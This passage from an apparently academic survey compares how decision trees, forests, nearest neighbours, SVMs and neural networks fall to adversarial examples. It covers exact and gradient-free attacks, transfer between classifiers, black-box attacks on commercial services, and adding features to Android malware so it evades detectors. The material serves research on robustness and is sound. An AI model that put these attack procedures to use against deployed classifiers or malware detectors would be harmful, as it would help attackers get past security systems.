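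Eᵀ(wₐ − w_b)

An SVM on raw pixels has no E, so the direction becomes wₐ − w_b, which is the ordinary attack on a linear classifier. This direction exists whether or not any features overlap.

Superposition cannot be the cause of all adversarial examples, because linear classifiers also fail under attack. Its supporters could reply that an image contains more strokes and textures than pixels, so features already overlap in the input. But that overlap would be a property of the data and would affect every classifier that takes pixels as input, so supporters would have to give up the claim that the weakness comes from how networks store features.

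Supporters of this view could also accept that linear classifiers and networks fail for separate reasons. An attack that exploits overlaps inside a network should then have little effect on a linear SVM, so frequent transfer from networks to linear SVMs would be strong evidence against this position.

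## Are trees and nearest neighbours hard to attack, or only hard to attack with gradients?

Decision trees and nearest-neighbour votes have flat scores, so gradient attacks fail on them no matter how small a change to the image would produce a wrong label. To measure how small that change can be, researchers have built attacks that don't need gradients, some of which find the smallest change exactly.

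The four explanations lead to different expectations for trees and nearest neighbours. If classifiers fail because training leaves empty regions unconstrained, trees should be easy to fool, since each leaf gives one label to a large and mostly empty box of image space. Nearest neighbours should do better, because an image very close to a stored image takes that image's label. If nearly linear scores are the cause, trees should do better, because a tree that tests one pixel at a time does not sum over pixels, while nearest neighbours act as a linear classifier between any two stored images. If the cause lies in the data, both should be easy to fool, along with every other accurate classifier. If only certain designs are weak, trees and nearest neighbours could resist even an exact attack.

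### Finding another leaf

Papernot and colleagues introduced what they believed to be the first attack on decision trees. The attacker finds the leaf that the image reaches, then searches the other side of the last test before it for a leaf with a different label. If there is none, the attacker moves up one test and searches again. After finding one, the attacker changes only the pixels tested on the way to the new leaf.

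An example tree has three tests. The first checks whether pixel 100 is above 0.5, and the result determines which pixel the tree checks next.

| Pixel 100 above 0.5? | Next test | Label if no | Label if yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Pixel 300 above 0.2? | 7 | 3 |
| Yes | Pixel 500 above 0.6? | 3 | 7 |

Suppose an image has the values 0.4, 0.9 and 0.8 at pixels 100, 300 and 500. Pixel 100 is not above 0.5 and pixel 300 is above 0.2, so the tree labels the image a 3. The last test was on pixel 300, and its other branch leads to a leaf labelled 7, so the attacker can change the label to 7 by lowering that pixel from 0.9 to 0.2.

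A much smaller change, of just over 0.1, also turns the label into a 7. Raising pixel 100 from 0.4 to just over 0.5 sends the image to the test on pixel 500, which it already passes. The path search misses this attack because it stops at the first suitable leaf, and reaching a leaf that is nearby in the tree can require a large change to the image.

Papernot and colleagues' attack on decision trees changed images by an average of only 1.05% in the ℓ1 norm, even though they did not try to minimise the change. The average was 11.5% for their attacks on a neural network, logistic regression and a linear SVM. They chose the 11.5% themselves to make those three attacks comparable, so these figures don't show that trees are eleven times as easy to fool.

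For a single tree, an exact attack is also easy. Each leaf corresponds to a box in image space, with a range of allowed values for every pixel tested on the way to that leaf. The attacker measures how far the image is from each box with a different label and moves the image into the closest one. In the example, the two boxes labelled 7 are 0.7 and 0.1 away. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) compared the path search with an exact attack on nine two-class problems and found that the path search made changes between 1.15 and 5 times as large as necessary.

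### An exact attack on a whole forest

An exact attack is harder on forests and boosted trees because their score is a sum over trees. The attacker has to pick one leaf in every tree so that a single image reaches all of them. With 1,000 trees of 16 leaves each, there are about 10¹²⁰⁴ combinations of leaves.

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) proved in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* that no efficient method can find adversarial inputs for every possible tree ensemble unless P = NP. They did this by converting 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", into trees. Each clause becomes a small tree with three tests. With 13 clauses, the leaf for "this clause is false" has the value −13, and every other leaf has the value 1. One false clause makes the total negative, so any input with a positive score solves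 the problem.

Trees from ordinary training may be much easier to attack than this worst case. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore wrote the attack as a mixed-integer linear programme, for which good general software exists. Such a programme minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to 0 or 1.

The three-test tree shows how this works. Let a, b and c equal 1 when pixels 100, 300 and 500 are above their thresholds, and 0 otherwise. Let u₁ to u₄ stand for the four leaves in the order of the table, with a 1 for the leaf that the image reaches. The attacker solves

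minimise 0.1a + 0.7(1 − b) + 0.2(1 − c)

subject to

- u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄ = 1
- u₃ + u₄ = a
- u₂ ≤ b ≤ 1 − u₁
- u₄ ≤ c ≤ 1 − u₃
- −u₁ + u₂ + u₃ − u₄ ≤ 0

The first line is the ℓ1 change needed to alter each test's answer. The first constraint makes the image reach exactly one leaf, and the next three make that leaf agree with the tests. The last counts a leaf labelled 3 as +1 and a leaf labelled 7 as −1, and requires the total to favour 7. The solution is a = b = c = 1 and u₄ = 1, with an ℓ1 change of 0.1, which is the smaller attack that the path search missed.

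In an ensemble, every tree has its own leaf variables, and the last constraint sums the leaf values of all the trees. If one tree tests a pixel against 0.3 and another tests the same pixel against 0.5, one more constraint is needed, because a pixel above 0.5 must also be above 0.3.

Kantchelian and colleagues used this attack to compare seven classifiers that tell handwritten 2s from 6s. They trained on 11,876 MNIST images and attacked 100 test images that all seven classified correctly. They measured the smallest change in ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ0 (the number of changed pixels).

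| Classifier | Test error | Attack | How hard to fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (1,000) | 0.25% | Exact | In the bottom two in every norm |
| Random forest (80 trees) | 0.20% | Exact | In the bottom two in every norm |
| Logistic regression, ℓ1 penalty | 1.5% | Exact | Much easier than with an ℓ2 penalty |
| Logistic regression, ℓ2 penalty | 1.5% | Exact | Much harder than with an ℓ1 penalty |
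| Highest of 30 linear scores per digit | 0.20% | Exact | About the same as the neural network |
| Neural network, three hidden layers | 0.25% | Approximate | About the same as the 30 linear scores |
| RBF SVM | 0.25% | Approximate | Apparently the hardest |

The tree ensembles were among the most accurate classifiers and also the easiest to fool. The neural network and the RBF SVM were tested only with approximate attacks, so they may be easier to fool than they appear. But the three linear-based classifiers were tested with exact attacks and were still harder to fool than the trees, so weaker attacks on the other classifiers don't fully explain the trees' low rank.

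Kantchelian and colleagues present this as evidence against the linear explanation, since a boosted ensemble is extremely nonlinear and was still easier to fool than the network. It does show that a model can be easy to fool without having a nearly linear score, but small effects could still be adding up. The boosted model has up to 15,000 threshold tests, or about 19 per pixel, and sums 1,000 leaf values. A faint change to the whole image can cross many thresholds and move the score a little at each, so the many small jumps together approximate a gradual change. This can't be the full explanation, because the trees were also the easiest to fool when the attacker changed as few pixels as possible.

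The same researchers tried to harden the boosted trees. In each training round, they added a copy of every training image with up to 28 pixels altered to mislead the current model, for a total of more than 11 million altered images. The exact attack was too slow, so they used a greedy one that repeatedly changes whichever single pixel helps most. The hardened model had a test error of 0.20%, and an attacker had to change more pixels to fool it than to fool the RBF SVM. But it was easier to fool than the original boosted trees when the size of the change was measured by ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞. The training had made it more resistant to large changes in a few pixels but less resistant to small changes in many.

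### Making nearest neighbours smooth

For nearest neighbours, Papernot and colleagues kept the gradient attack and changed the classifier. Their smoothed version lets every stored image vote, with a weight that falls quickly with distance:

score for a class = Σ yᵢ e^(−dᵢ²) / Σ e^(−dᵢ²)

Here dᵢ is the distance to stored image i, and yᵢ is 1 if that image belongs to the class and 0 if not. This score has a gradient everywhere, so the attacker can run FGSM on the smoothed version and submit the resulting image to the real classifier.

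This approach can produce a slope too small for a gradient attack to use. Suppose an image is 3 away from p, a stored image of its own class, and 5 away from q, a stored image of another class. The weights are e⁻⁹ and e⁻²⁵, so p has 99.99999% of the vote and the slope is almost zero. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2018) divides the squared distances by a constant tuned to make the attack as strong as possible. With a constant of 16, p's share drops to 73% and the slope becomes usable. However, distant images now influence the score, even though they have no effect on the classifier under attack.

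### Projecting onto a neighbour's region

An exact attack on nearest neighbours with k = 1 uses geometry instead of gradients. Each stored image has a region containing all the images that are closer to it than to any other stored image. For every stored image of another class, the attacker finds the point in that image's region closest to the starting image, then keeps the closest of these points.

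With only p and q stored, the boundary is the flat surface halfway between them. If p and q are 4 apart, the starting image's distance from the boundary is

(5² − 3²) / (2 × 4) = 2

The shortest route to the boundary runs parallel to the line from p to q. An attacker who heads straight for q instead crosses the boundary only after a distance of 2.5. Wang and colleagues also test this simpler attack.

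With thousands of stored images, the point just beyond that boundary may be nearest to another image of the original class. The attacker therefore has to find a point that is closer to q than to every other stored image. Linear inequalities define the region of such points around each stored image, so standard software can find the point in each region that is closest to the original image. Larger values of k are harder because every set of k stored images can have its own region. With 2,000 stored images, there are 1.3 billion sets of three and 265 trillion sets of five.

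Yang and colleagues noticed that trees and forests also divide image space into flat-sided regions with one label each, so the same procedure, which they call the region-based attack, works for all of them. When there are too many regions to check, an approximate version checks only those around the 50 or 100 closest training images with a different label.

The table gives Yang and colleagues' results for telling 1s from 7s in MNIST. Each figure is the average size of the change over 100 correctly classified images, so a lower figure means a better attack. Yang and colleagues compressed every image to 25 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the images vary most. They then scaled these numbers to run from 0 to 1 and measured changes to them in ℓ∞, so the figures are not comparable with budgets for raw pixels.

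| Attack | k = 1 | k = 3 | Single tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the smoothed version | 0.262 | 0.269 | – | – |
| Straight towards other-class images | 0.161 | 0.221 | – | – |
| Path search | – | – | 0.219 | – |
| Labels only | 0.251 | 0.261 | 0.171 | 0.250 |
| Region-based, approximate | 0.073 | 0.097 | – | 0.250 |
| Region-based, exact | 0.070 | – | 0.123 | – |

Testing the k = 1 classifier only with the smoothed gradient would make it look almost four times as robust as it is. The approximate region-based attack comes within 5% of the exact one, which suggests that it also works well at k = 3, where an exact attack takes too long.

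A single tree was harder to fool than nearest neighbours with k = 1 on this problem and on six of the other eight, with exact attacks on both classifiers. Trees did better here than in the experiment with 2s and 6s, although the two studies compare them with different classifiers. The compressed features may be part of the reason. Most pixels in a digit are blank, so a tree on raw pixels can have a threshold that a trace of ink will cross, and the compressed features have no such blank background. Yang and colleagues also limited their trees to five tests in a row. The forest's 0.250 may be too high, since neither attack on it was exact.

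### A better gradient for nearest neighbours

Gradients can work well against nearest neighbours if the attacker computes them from the distances to stored images. The attack in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2020) picks a few stored images near the starting image, half from its own class and half from one other class. Gradient descent then pulls the image towards the second group and pushes it away from the first. The pull towards a stored image stops once it is close enough to count among the k nearest. Because the image's neighbours change as it moves, the attack regularly picks new stored images.

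Sitawarin and Wagner tested this on 3s and 5s at the full 784 pixels, with 1,000 stored images per digit. The table gives the average ℓ2 change and the total running time.

| Attack | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region-based, exact | 2.48 (30 hours) | – | – |
| Region-based, approximate | 2.48 (2 hours) | 2.99 (11 hours) | 3.25 (44 hours) |
| Their earlier gradient attack | 3.43 (1 minute) | 3.91 (1 minute) | 3.98 (1 minute) |
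| Their new gradient attack | 2.75 (5 minutes) | 2.97 (5 minutes) | 3.09 (5 minutes) |

At k = 1, the new attack finds changes only 11% larger than the smallest possible, in a tiny fraction of the time needed to find the smallest. At k = 3 and k = 5, it beats the approximate region-based attack. Nearest neighbours are therefore not hard to attack, even with gradients, as long as the attacker computes the gradients from something other than the vote counts, which are flat.

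A change of 2.48 is small. Spread evenly over the image, it comes to 0.09 per pixel, about a third of the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues allowed.

### More neighbours

Larger k seems to improve robustness in both tables, though some of the measured increase may come from attacks getting weaker as k grows. Wang and colleagues studied the effect of k mathematically, for two classes and a training set that keeps growing.

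As the number of stored images grows, a nearest-neighbour classifier with a fixed k provably loses all protection against small changes wherever labels are uncertain. In a region of smudged digits where 90% are 1s and 10% are 7s, with k = 3, the chance that the three stored images nearest to a given spot are all 7s is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. But among 5,000 separate spots, the chance that at least one has three 7s as its nearest neighbours is 99.3%. As more images are stored, such a spot turns up arbitrarily close to any image in the region, so the smallest change that flips the label shrinks to zero.

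Measuring accuracy would not reveal this, because more data makes the classifier with k = 1 easier to fool without making it less accurate. It still labels 82% of the images in that region correctly, compared with 90% for the best possible classifier.

The result doesn't apply in regions where every image has a definite label, and Wang and colleagues show that nearest neighbours become accurate and robust there with enough data. Most MNIST digits are unambiguous, so the theorem explains little about why nearest neighbours fail on them. A more likely reason is that there are too few training images.

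Letting k grow with the training set makes nearest neighbours more robust in uncertain regions. They become as robust as the classifier that always picks the more probable label if k is at least of the order of √(d n log n), where d is the number of pixels and n the number of training images. For MNIST, this is about 22,700, ignoring an unknown constant. Each digit has only about 6,000 training images, so most of the votes would come from images of other digits. Wang and colleagues accept that such values are too high to use.

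### Pruning the training set

Instead of raising k, one can remove stored images that lie close to images of a different class, since these make a classifier with k = 1 easy to attack. If every two stored images of different classes are at least 2r apart, then an image at distance t from its nearest stored image keeps its label unless the attacker moves it by at least r − t, measured with the classifier's own distance.

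Wang and colleagues keep every training image whose label clearly agrees with the labels of nearby images, then remove as few of the others as they can to separate the classes. On 1s and 7s, with 1,000 training images of each, this pruning made the classifier slightly less accurate under small attacks and more accurate under large ones.

Yang and colleagues drop the first step and remove as few images as possible, which they call adversarial pruning. With two classes, choosing which images to remove is a matching problem that a computer can solve quickly. With three or more, finding the smallest set to remove is NP-hard, but a greedy method removes at most twice as many images as necessary. One can then train any classifier on the remaining images. The table shows the effect on 1s and 7s, again in compressed features. Each cell gives the accuracy on unaltered images, followed by the average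 change needed to fool the classifier.

| Classifier | All 13,007 images | r = 0.3 (11,128 images) | r = 0.5 (6,783 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, k = 1 | 97.5%, 0.070 | 96.5%, 0.097 | 81.0%, 0.118 |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 3 | 98.5%, 0.097 | 96.0%, 0.110 | 79.5%, 0.141 |
| Single tree | 97.5%, 0.123 | 95.5%, 0.162 | 83.0%, 0.316 |
| Random forest | 97.0%, 0.250 | 94.5%, 0.314 | 80.0%, 0.359 |

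Removing 14% of the images made all four classifiers harder to fool and lowered each one's accuracy by 1 to 2.5 percentage points. The stronger setting removed nearly half the images and lowered accuracy far more. The limits of pruning are even clearer with T-shirts and shirts from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. At r = 0.3, pruning removed 4,652 of 12,000 images and made nearest neighbours with k = 1 about 2.6 times as hard to fool. At r = 0.5, pruning removed half the images and accuracy fell to 49.5%, no better than guessing between the two classes.

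These results give some support to the view that the cause lies in the data. One change to the training set, made without any knowledge of the classifier, helped methods as different as a forest and a nearest-neighbour rule. Adding attacked copies of the training images, the usual defence for networks, made nearest neighbours easier to fool. With k = 1, the change to an image needed to fool the classifier on 1s and 7s fell by 12%, probably because the extra copies bring images with different labels closer together.

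### Attacks that only see the output

All the attacks so far require full knowledge of the classifier, except for the labels-only row in the table of attacks. An attacker who can only submit images has to learn from the classifier's outputs, which may be scores or just labels.

If the attacker can see the classifier's scores, the obvious approach is to change each pixel slightly and measure how the score changes. This estimates the gradient, so it fails on a tree just as PGD does. Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Machine Learning as an Adversarial Service*, instead train a second neural network to produce the altered images. They aim the attack at neural networks, but report that the altered images can also fool random forests, SVMs and nearest neighbours.

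Labels alone are enough for the boundary attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, designed to work on any classifier. It starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, such as random noise, and gradually brings it closer to the original picture. Each round has two parts:

1. The attacker takes a small random step sideways, which keeps the distance to the original the same, and checks that the label is still wrong.
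2. If it is, the attacker takes a small step towards the original and checks again.

The attacker undoes any step that restores the correct label. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a sideways step, about half of these steps should leave the image misclassified, so the attacker shortens them when far fewer do.

The boundary attack fooled an MNIST network with a median change of 0.060 per pixel (root mean square). Two strong gradient attacks needed 0.047 and 0.066, and FGSM needed 0.20. But on a large network that classifies photographs, the boundary attack took 1.2 million predictions to converge, while the gradient attack DeepFool needed about 7 predictions and 37 gradients. An attacker can stop much earlier if a barely visible change is good enough.

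Brendel and colleagues tested networks whose gradients had been made useless, though they did not test trees or nearest neighbours. The networks were trained with defensive distillation, which pushes outputs so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient vanishes, much as it did in the network that stalled Biggio and colleagues' attack in 2013. FGSM failed completely on a distilled MNIST network. The boundary attack succeeded with a change of 0.065, only slightly more than the 0.060 needed for the ordinary network, so distillation had hidden the gradient without removing the nearby inputs that the network misclassified.

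For the labels-only row in the table of attacks, Yang and colleagues ran a different method, by Cheng and colleagues, on trees and nearest neighbours. It found changes 1.4 times as large as necessary for the single tree and 3.6 times as large for nearest neighbours with k = 1. For random forests, it beat the approximate region-based attack in four of the nine problems, though that attack has full knowledge of the forest. An attacker who sees only a forest's labels may therefore do about as well as one with full knowledge of it, at least with current approximate attacks.

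More recent work has cut the number of queries. Attacks of this kind often compare directions by measuring the distance to the boundary along each one, which takes a series of queries per direction. *ADBA* (2024) avoids this measurement by trying two directions at the same distance. If only one fools the classifier, that direction is the better one.

### Compared with a neural network

Sitawarin and Wagner also attacked an ordinary convolutional network and a nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 5, both trained on the full MNIST set. Fooling the network took an average ℓ2 change of 1.40, and fooling the nearest-neighbour classifier took 2.19. Both figures could be too high, because none of the attacks was guaranteed to find the smallest change that works. The nearest-neighbour classifier was less accurate on unaltered digits, at 96.7% against the network's 98.8%.

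Sitawarin and Wagner's earlier attack needed a change of 3.32 to fool the same nearest-neighbour classifier, which made the classifier seem more robust than a network trained to resist attacks (2.83). More than half of its apparent lead over the ordinary network came from the weakness of that earlier attack.

Lacking a gradient doesn't protect trees or nearest neighbours from attack, though nearest neighbours do seem moderately harder to fool than an ordinary network on digits. Trees on raw pixels have no such advantage. The linear explanation doesn't easily account for their weakness, because a single tree doesn't add up contributions from many pixels. The missing-data explanation fits better, because it predicts both that weakness and the modest advantage of staying close to stored images. A cause in the data would explain why every method fails, but not why an RBF SVM is harder to fool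 than a forest trained on the same 2s and 6s, so a classifier's design still affects how large a change the attacker needs.

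## Do attacks made on one kind of classifier work on another?

Small changes to an image can fool decision forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and neural networks. These classifiers may share a weakness, or each may have its own. Testing whether attacks transfer helps to distinguish these possibilities, because an attack computed on one classifier should work on another only if both are sensitive to the same change.

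If attacks work because the training data leave regions of image space empty, they should transfer better between classifiers of the same kind than between different kinds, since an RBF SVM and a tree label those regions by different rules. If nearly linear scores are the cause, transfer between a surrogate and a target of any kind should increase with the alignment between their gradients. This explanation makes no prediction for trees, which have no useful gradient. If the cause is in the data itself, attacks should transfer between all accurate classifiers, including trees. If each design has its own weakness, attacks should mostly fail to transfer between kinds.

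### Five kinds of classifier on the same digits

Papernot and colleagues compared five kinds of MNIST classifier: a convolutional network, ten-class logistic regression, a linear SVM, a single decision tree, and nearest neighbours with k = 1. They trained all five on the same 50,000 images, computed attacks on each, and tried those attacks on all five. They also tried them on a sixth target, which combined the five classifiers' predictions by vote.

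The attacks on the network, logistic regression and the smoothed version of nearest neighbours used FGSM with ε = 0.25, and the attack on the tree used the path search. The attack on the SVM moved each image a fixed distance in the direction opposite to the weights for its digit. The table gives the main results.

| Attack computed on | Target | Target's error |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Linear SVM | 91.43% |
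| Logistic regression | Decision tree | 87.42% |
| Logistic regression | Vote of all five | 44.14% |
| Each of the five in turn | Decision tree | 47.20% to 89.29% |
| Each of the five in turn | Neural network | 0.82% to 38.27% |

The first row is unsurprising because logistic regression and a linear SVM both compute a weighted sum of the pixels. The tree's high error is more interesting because a tree doesn't compute one.

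The ranges in the last two rows appear to include direct attacks on the target. Papernot and colleagues note that logistic regression was a better surrogate than the network for every target except the network itself. The 38.27% is therefore probably the network's error under direct attack, with attacks made on the other four surrogates causing it fewer errors.

The five classifiers' vote failed about half as often as the SVM or the tree. The attacks made on logistic regression fooled the SVM and the tree on at least 79% of the images each, and presumably fooled logistic regression itself about as often. If those three had usually chosen the same wrong digit, they would have outvoted the other two more often. Evidently, the same change to an image can lead different classifiers to choose different wrong digits.

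Papernot and colleagues also trained five copies of each kind of classifier on separate sets of 10,000 images and tried each copy's attacks on the others. Attacks on one logistic regression fooled the other copies more than 94% of the time, and attacks on one network fooled the other networks at least 49% of the time. Attacks transferred less often between copies of the SVMs, trees and nearest neighbours. Papernot and colleagues suggest that the SVM's wide margin might explain its resistance, but they also used a smaller attack on the SVMs, with an ℓ2 length of 1.5, while FGSM at the ε of 0.3 used here can have a length of up to 8.4.

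### How much the digit experiment proves

The main experiment made large changes to the images. The attack on the SVM had an ℓ2 length of 5, more than three times the average change that Sitawarin and Wagner needed to fool an ordinary network. Papernot and colleagues tuned the attacks on the network and logistic regression to match the SVM attack in average ℓ1 size. At ε = 0.25, FGSM can move a blank pixel a quarter of the way to full ink. People can still read the digit, but they will also notice a grey haze around it.

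A change this large may fool a second classifier simply because it damages the image. Testing random noise of the same size would show how often that happens, but Papernot and colleagues report no such test. The missing test matters most for the decision tree, because a trace of ink may be enough to cross some of its thresholds. There is better evidence for transfer from networks to linear classifiers. In the experiment by Szegedy and colleagues, attacks computed on a network fooled a linear classifier far more often than larger random noise did.

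The attacks on the tree, by contrast, were only about a tenth as large as those on the network, logistic regression and the SVM, because the path search has no setting that makes the change larger. The 0.82% in the last row of the table probably comes from these attacks. It is lower than LeNet-5's error rate on unaltered digits, so the attacks had almost no effect on the network. Perhaps the network doesn't share the tree's weaknesses, or perhaps the changes were just too small.

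The figures also include images that the target would have misclassified without an attack, but these make little difference to the high rates. Even if the tree misclassified 15% of unaltered digits, the attacks would still account for at least 32 percentage points of its lowest rate, 47.20%.

### Copying a classifier through its answers

In the main experiment, the surrogate and the target had the same training set, which a real attacker is unlikely to possess. Papernot and colleagues therefore also trained surrogates from the target's answers, starting with just 100 images:

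1. The attacker submits the images to the target and records the labels.
2. The attacker trains a surrogate on these labels.
3. From each image x, the attacker makes a new one, x + λ · sign(∇ₓf_y(x)), where f_y is the surrogate's output for the label y that the target gave.
4. The attacker submits the new images to the target, adds them to the collection and returns to step 2.

With λ = 0.1, every pixel moves by 0.1 in the direction that most affects the surrogate's output. The attacker queries the target with these images to learn whether the target's output changes in the same places. The collection of images doubles each round, so the attacker has made 800 queries after three rounds and 6,400 after six.

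Papernot and colleagues added two refinements. Reversing the sign of λ every three rounds made most surrogates more accurate, perhaps because the reversed steps move images away from their labelled class and towards the boundary. To save queries, the attacker can also stop doubling the collection after the third round and instead add 400 new images per round, chosen at random, so that six rounds take 2,000 queries.

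The table shows how often a surrogate and its target gave the same label to the MNIST test images after nine rounds. These runs used the reversals but not the method for reducing the number of queries.

| Surrogate | Network | Logistic regression | Linear SVM | Decision tree | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 89.28% | 89.16% | 83.79% | 61.10% | 85.67% |
| Logistic regression | 69.20% | 84.01% | 82.19% | 34.14% | 71.02% |

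The decision tree was the hardest classifier to copy, though it was the easiest to fool in the main experiment, so an attack on a tree apparently doesn't need a surrogate that closely resembles it.

Linear SVMs failed as surrogates for anything except another SVM. They matched only about 12% of the labels from the network or from logistic regression, barely better than guessing among ten digits. The failure more likely came from the different rule Papernot and colleagues used to generate new images for the SVMs than from the way SVMs learn their boundaries, which is the cause they suspect. Logistic regression also picks the digit with the highest weighted sum, so a linear SVM with the right weights could reproduce its labels exactly.

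### Attacks on Amazon and Google

Papernot and colleagues then tried the method on two commercial services that trained classifiers for their customers. They uploaded the MNIST training set to each service and let it choose how to train its classifier. Amazon's classifier was 92.17% accurate on unaltered digits and Google's was 92% accurate. The table gives their error rates on FGSM images with ε = 0.3.

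| Surrogate | Queries | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 800 | 87.44% | 84.50% |
| Logistic regression | 800 | 96.19% | 88.94% |
| Network, with both refinements | 2,000 | 95.68% | 91.57% |
| Logistic regression, with both refinements | 2,000 | 95.83% | 97.72% |
| Network | 6,400 | 96.78% | 97.17% |
| Logistic regression | 6,400 | 96.43% | 92.05% |

We can use the services' accuracies on clean digits to correct for errors they would have made anyway. With 800 queries and logistic regression as the surrogate, the attack fooled Amazon's classifier on at least 95.9% of the digits it had originally classified correctly, and Google's on at least 88.0%.

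Papernot and colleagues also tried a defence on Google's service by adding their adversarial images to the training set and having the service train a new classifier. The new classifier got 91.25% of unaltered digits right, but attacks from a new neural-network surrogate fooled it 94.2% of the time after three rounds and 100% after six.

These attacks show that an outsider can fool a classifier while knowing little about it, but they are weaker evidence that attacks transfer between kinds of classifier. Amazon's classifier was a logistic regression, according to its documentation, so the best 800-query result came from attacking one logistic regression with another. Google never disclosed its method, but its classifier may also have been linear, since its 8% error is close to the 7.4% of the best linear classifier in the experiment by Szegedy and colleagues. The clearest case of transfer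 between kinds comes from the neural network surrogate, whose adversarial examples fooled Amazon's logistic regression 87.44% of the time after 800 queries.

### Strong regularisation makes a better surrogate

Demontis and colleagues ran a more careful test on MNIST 8s and 9s. They trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on 5,900 others, without using the target's outputs, and averaged the results over ten different splits of the data. They also varied how much the attack could change an image, up to an ℓ2 distance of 5. Each attack used the full amount allowed to make the surrogate as confident as possible in the wrong class.

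They trained two versions of each classifier. The strongly regularised version had a heavier penalty on large weights, which gives a smoother score. For the linear SVM, this meant setting C to 0.01 instead of 100. The random forests had 30 trees each and served only as targets, because the attack needs a gradient and random forests don't have one.

The table gives the error rates of four targets at a budget of 2. The SVMs and the network are the strongly regularised versions, and each tree in the forest applies at most eight tests to an image.

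| Attack computed on | Linear SVM | RBF SVM | Network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, weakly regularised | 11% | 6% | 12% | 49% |
| Linear SVM, strongly regularised | 70% | 50% | 59% | 57% |
| RBF SVM, weakly regularised | 51% | 38% | 48% | 55% |
| RBF SVM, strongly regularised | 66% | 53% | 60% | 57% |
| Network, weakly regularised | 49% | 33% | 46% | 54% |
| Network, strongly regularised | 63% | 47% | 58% | 56% |
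| The target itself | 79% | 66% | 73% | – |
| No attack | 2% | 1% | 2% | 2% |

Attacks from a strongly regularised linear SVM raised the network's error to 59%, about the same as attacks from another strongly regularised network (58%). Strong regularisation improved every kind of surrogate on average, but by very different amounts. Against the network, it made attacks from the linear SVM about five times as effective, but those from the RBF SVM or another network only about a quarter more effective. The kind of surrogate also mattered, since attacks from a strongly regularised logistic regression raised the network's error to only 35%. Even with only 1,180 training images, the strongly regularised linear SVM produced attacks that raised the network's error to 55%.

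Attacks from the weakly regularised linear SVM transferred badly, even to another SVM of the same kind. At a budget of 2, a direct attack fooled the first SVM on every image, but the same attack raised the error of a second, trained on other images, to only 27%. Both SVMs are linear, so a linear score does not guarantee transfer. Much of the first SVM's weakness must have come from the particular 5,900 images it was trained on. With weak regularisation, training can give a pixel a large weight because it happens to help with a few unusual digits, and another sample of digits would give it a different weight.

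The alignment between the classifiers' gradients fits this explanation. The average cosine between the gradients of a strongly regularised linear SVM and a strongly regularised network was 0.79 (about 38 degrees). It was 0.80 for two strongly regularised networks trained on different images, but only 0.14 (82 degrees) for two weakly regularised linear SVMs.

Demontis and colleagues compared the alignment of each pair of surrogate and target, excluding forests, with the error caused by the transferred attack divided by the error caused by a direct attack. The correlation was 0.91 at a budget of 1. The formula for transfer already implies some correlation for two linear classifiers, so the more informative result is that it also held for RBF SVMs and networks. An attacker can't measure the alignment without knowing the target's gradient, but can still follow the general advice to regularise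 the surrogate strongly.

At a budget of 5, attacks made on the strongly regularised linear SVM fooled all the SVMs and networks nearly every time. Attacks made on the weakly regularised one fooled the RBF SVM and the network in the table only about 60% of the time. Papernot and colleagues used an attack of the same length on their SVM, which is another reason to be cautious about their highest figures.

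### Why forests fail on digits but not on Android apps

The forest in the table had an error rate of 49% to 57% whichever surrogate the attacker used. Its error was still 45% to 54% with a budget of 1, at which most attacks barely affected the other classifiers.

Demontis and colleagues examined the trees and found one that labelled a digit an 8 if a certain pixel was above 0.002, and a 9 otherwise. The attack changed the label by raising this pixel from 0 to 0.028, about seven of the 255 grey levels. A threshold of 0.002 is half a grey level, so the test amounts to checking whether the pixel has any ink. Training produces such thresholds when a pixel is nearly always blank in one class and inked in the other. An ℓ2 attack changes almost every pixel slightly, so it is likely to cross a threshold like this somewhere on every path through a tree.

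This mechanism doesn't require the surrogate and the forest to share anything, since random specks of ink might cross the same thresholds. A forest that gave nearly every altered image the same label would also have an error near 50% on two equally common digits. Random noise of the same size would test this well. At a budget of 5, though, the best surrogates raised the forests' error to between 72% and 78%, which a single repeated label could not do. Large attacks therefore seem to push digits towards the wrong class for forests as well.

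The same researchers repeated the experiment on Android apps, using features that are either 0 or 1 and record, for example, whether an app requests a certain permission. The attacker could add up to 30 features to a malicious app but could not remove any. The table shows how often malware evaded four detectors when the attacker used a strongly regularised linear SVM as the surrogate. The detectors are also strongly regularised, except for the forest, which has a limit on tree depth instead.

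| Detector | Missed before the attack | Missed after 30 added features |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 11% | 90% |
| RBF SVM | 8% | 64% |
| Random forest | 5% | 11% |
| Ridge classifier | 8% | 25% |

Demontis and colleagues explain that an attack on so few features is unlikely to affect all the trees. This is plausible, but the experiments differed in the type of feature as well as the type of attack. A 0-or-1 feature can't be changed slightly, the way a trace of ink changes a pixel, so an attack has to change it completely to cross a threshold. The result also doesn't show that forests are secure against attackers who change only a few features, since nobody attacked these forests directly. When Kantchelian and colleagues used an exact attack on digits, tree ensembles were among the easiest classifiers to fool, even when measured by the number of pixels changed.

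The last row of the table shows the results for a ridge classifier, a linear classifier trained by minimising squared errors. It has the same form as the surrogate, and a direct attack with 30 added features evaded it every time, yet the transferred attack worked far less well on it than on the network. The gradient alignment with the surrogate was 0.51 for the network but only 0.12 for the ridge classifier, so two linear classifiers for the same task can have quite different weaknesses. Over all pairs of surrogate and target on this task, the correlation between alignment and relative success was 0.69, weaker than on digits.

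### Nearby boundaries

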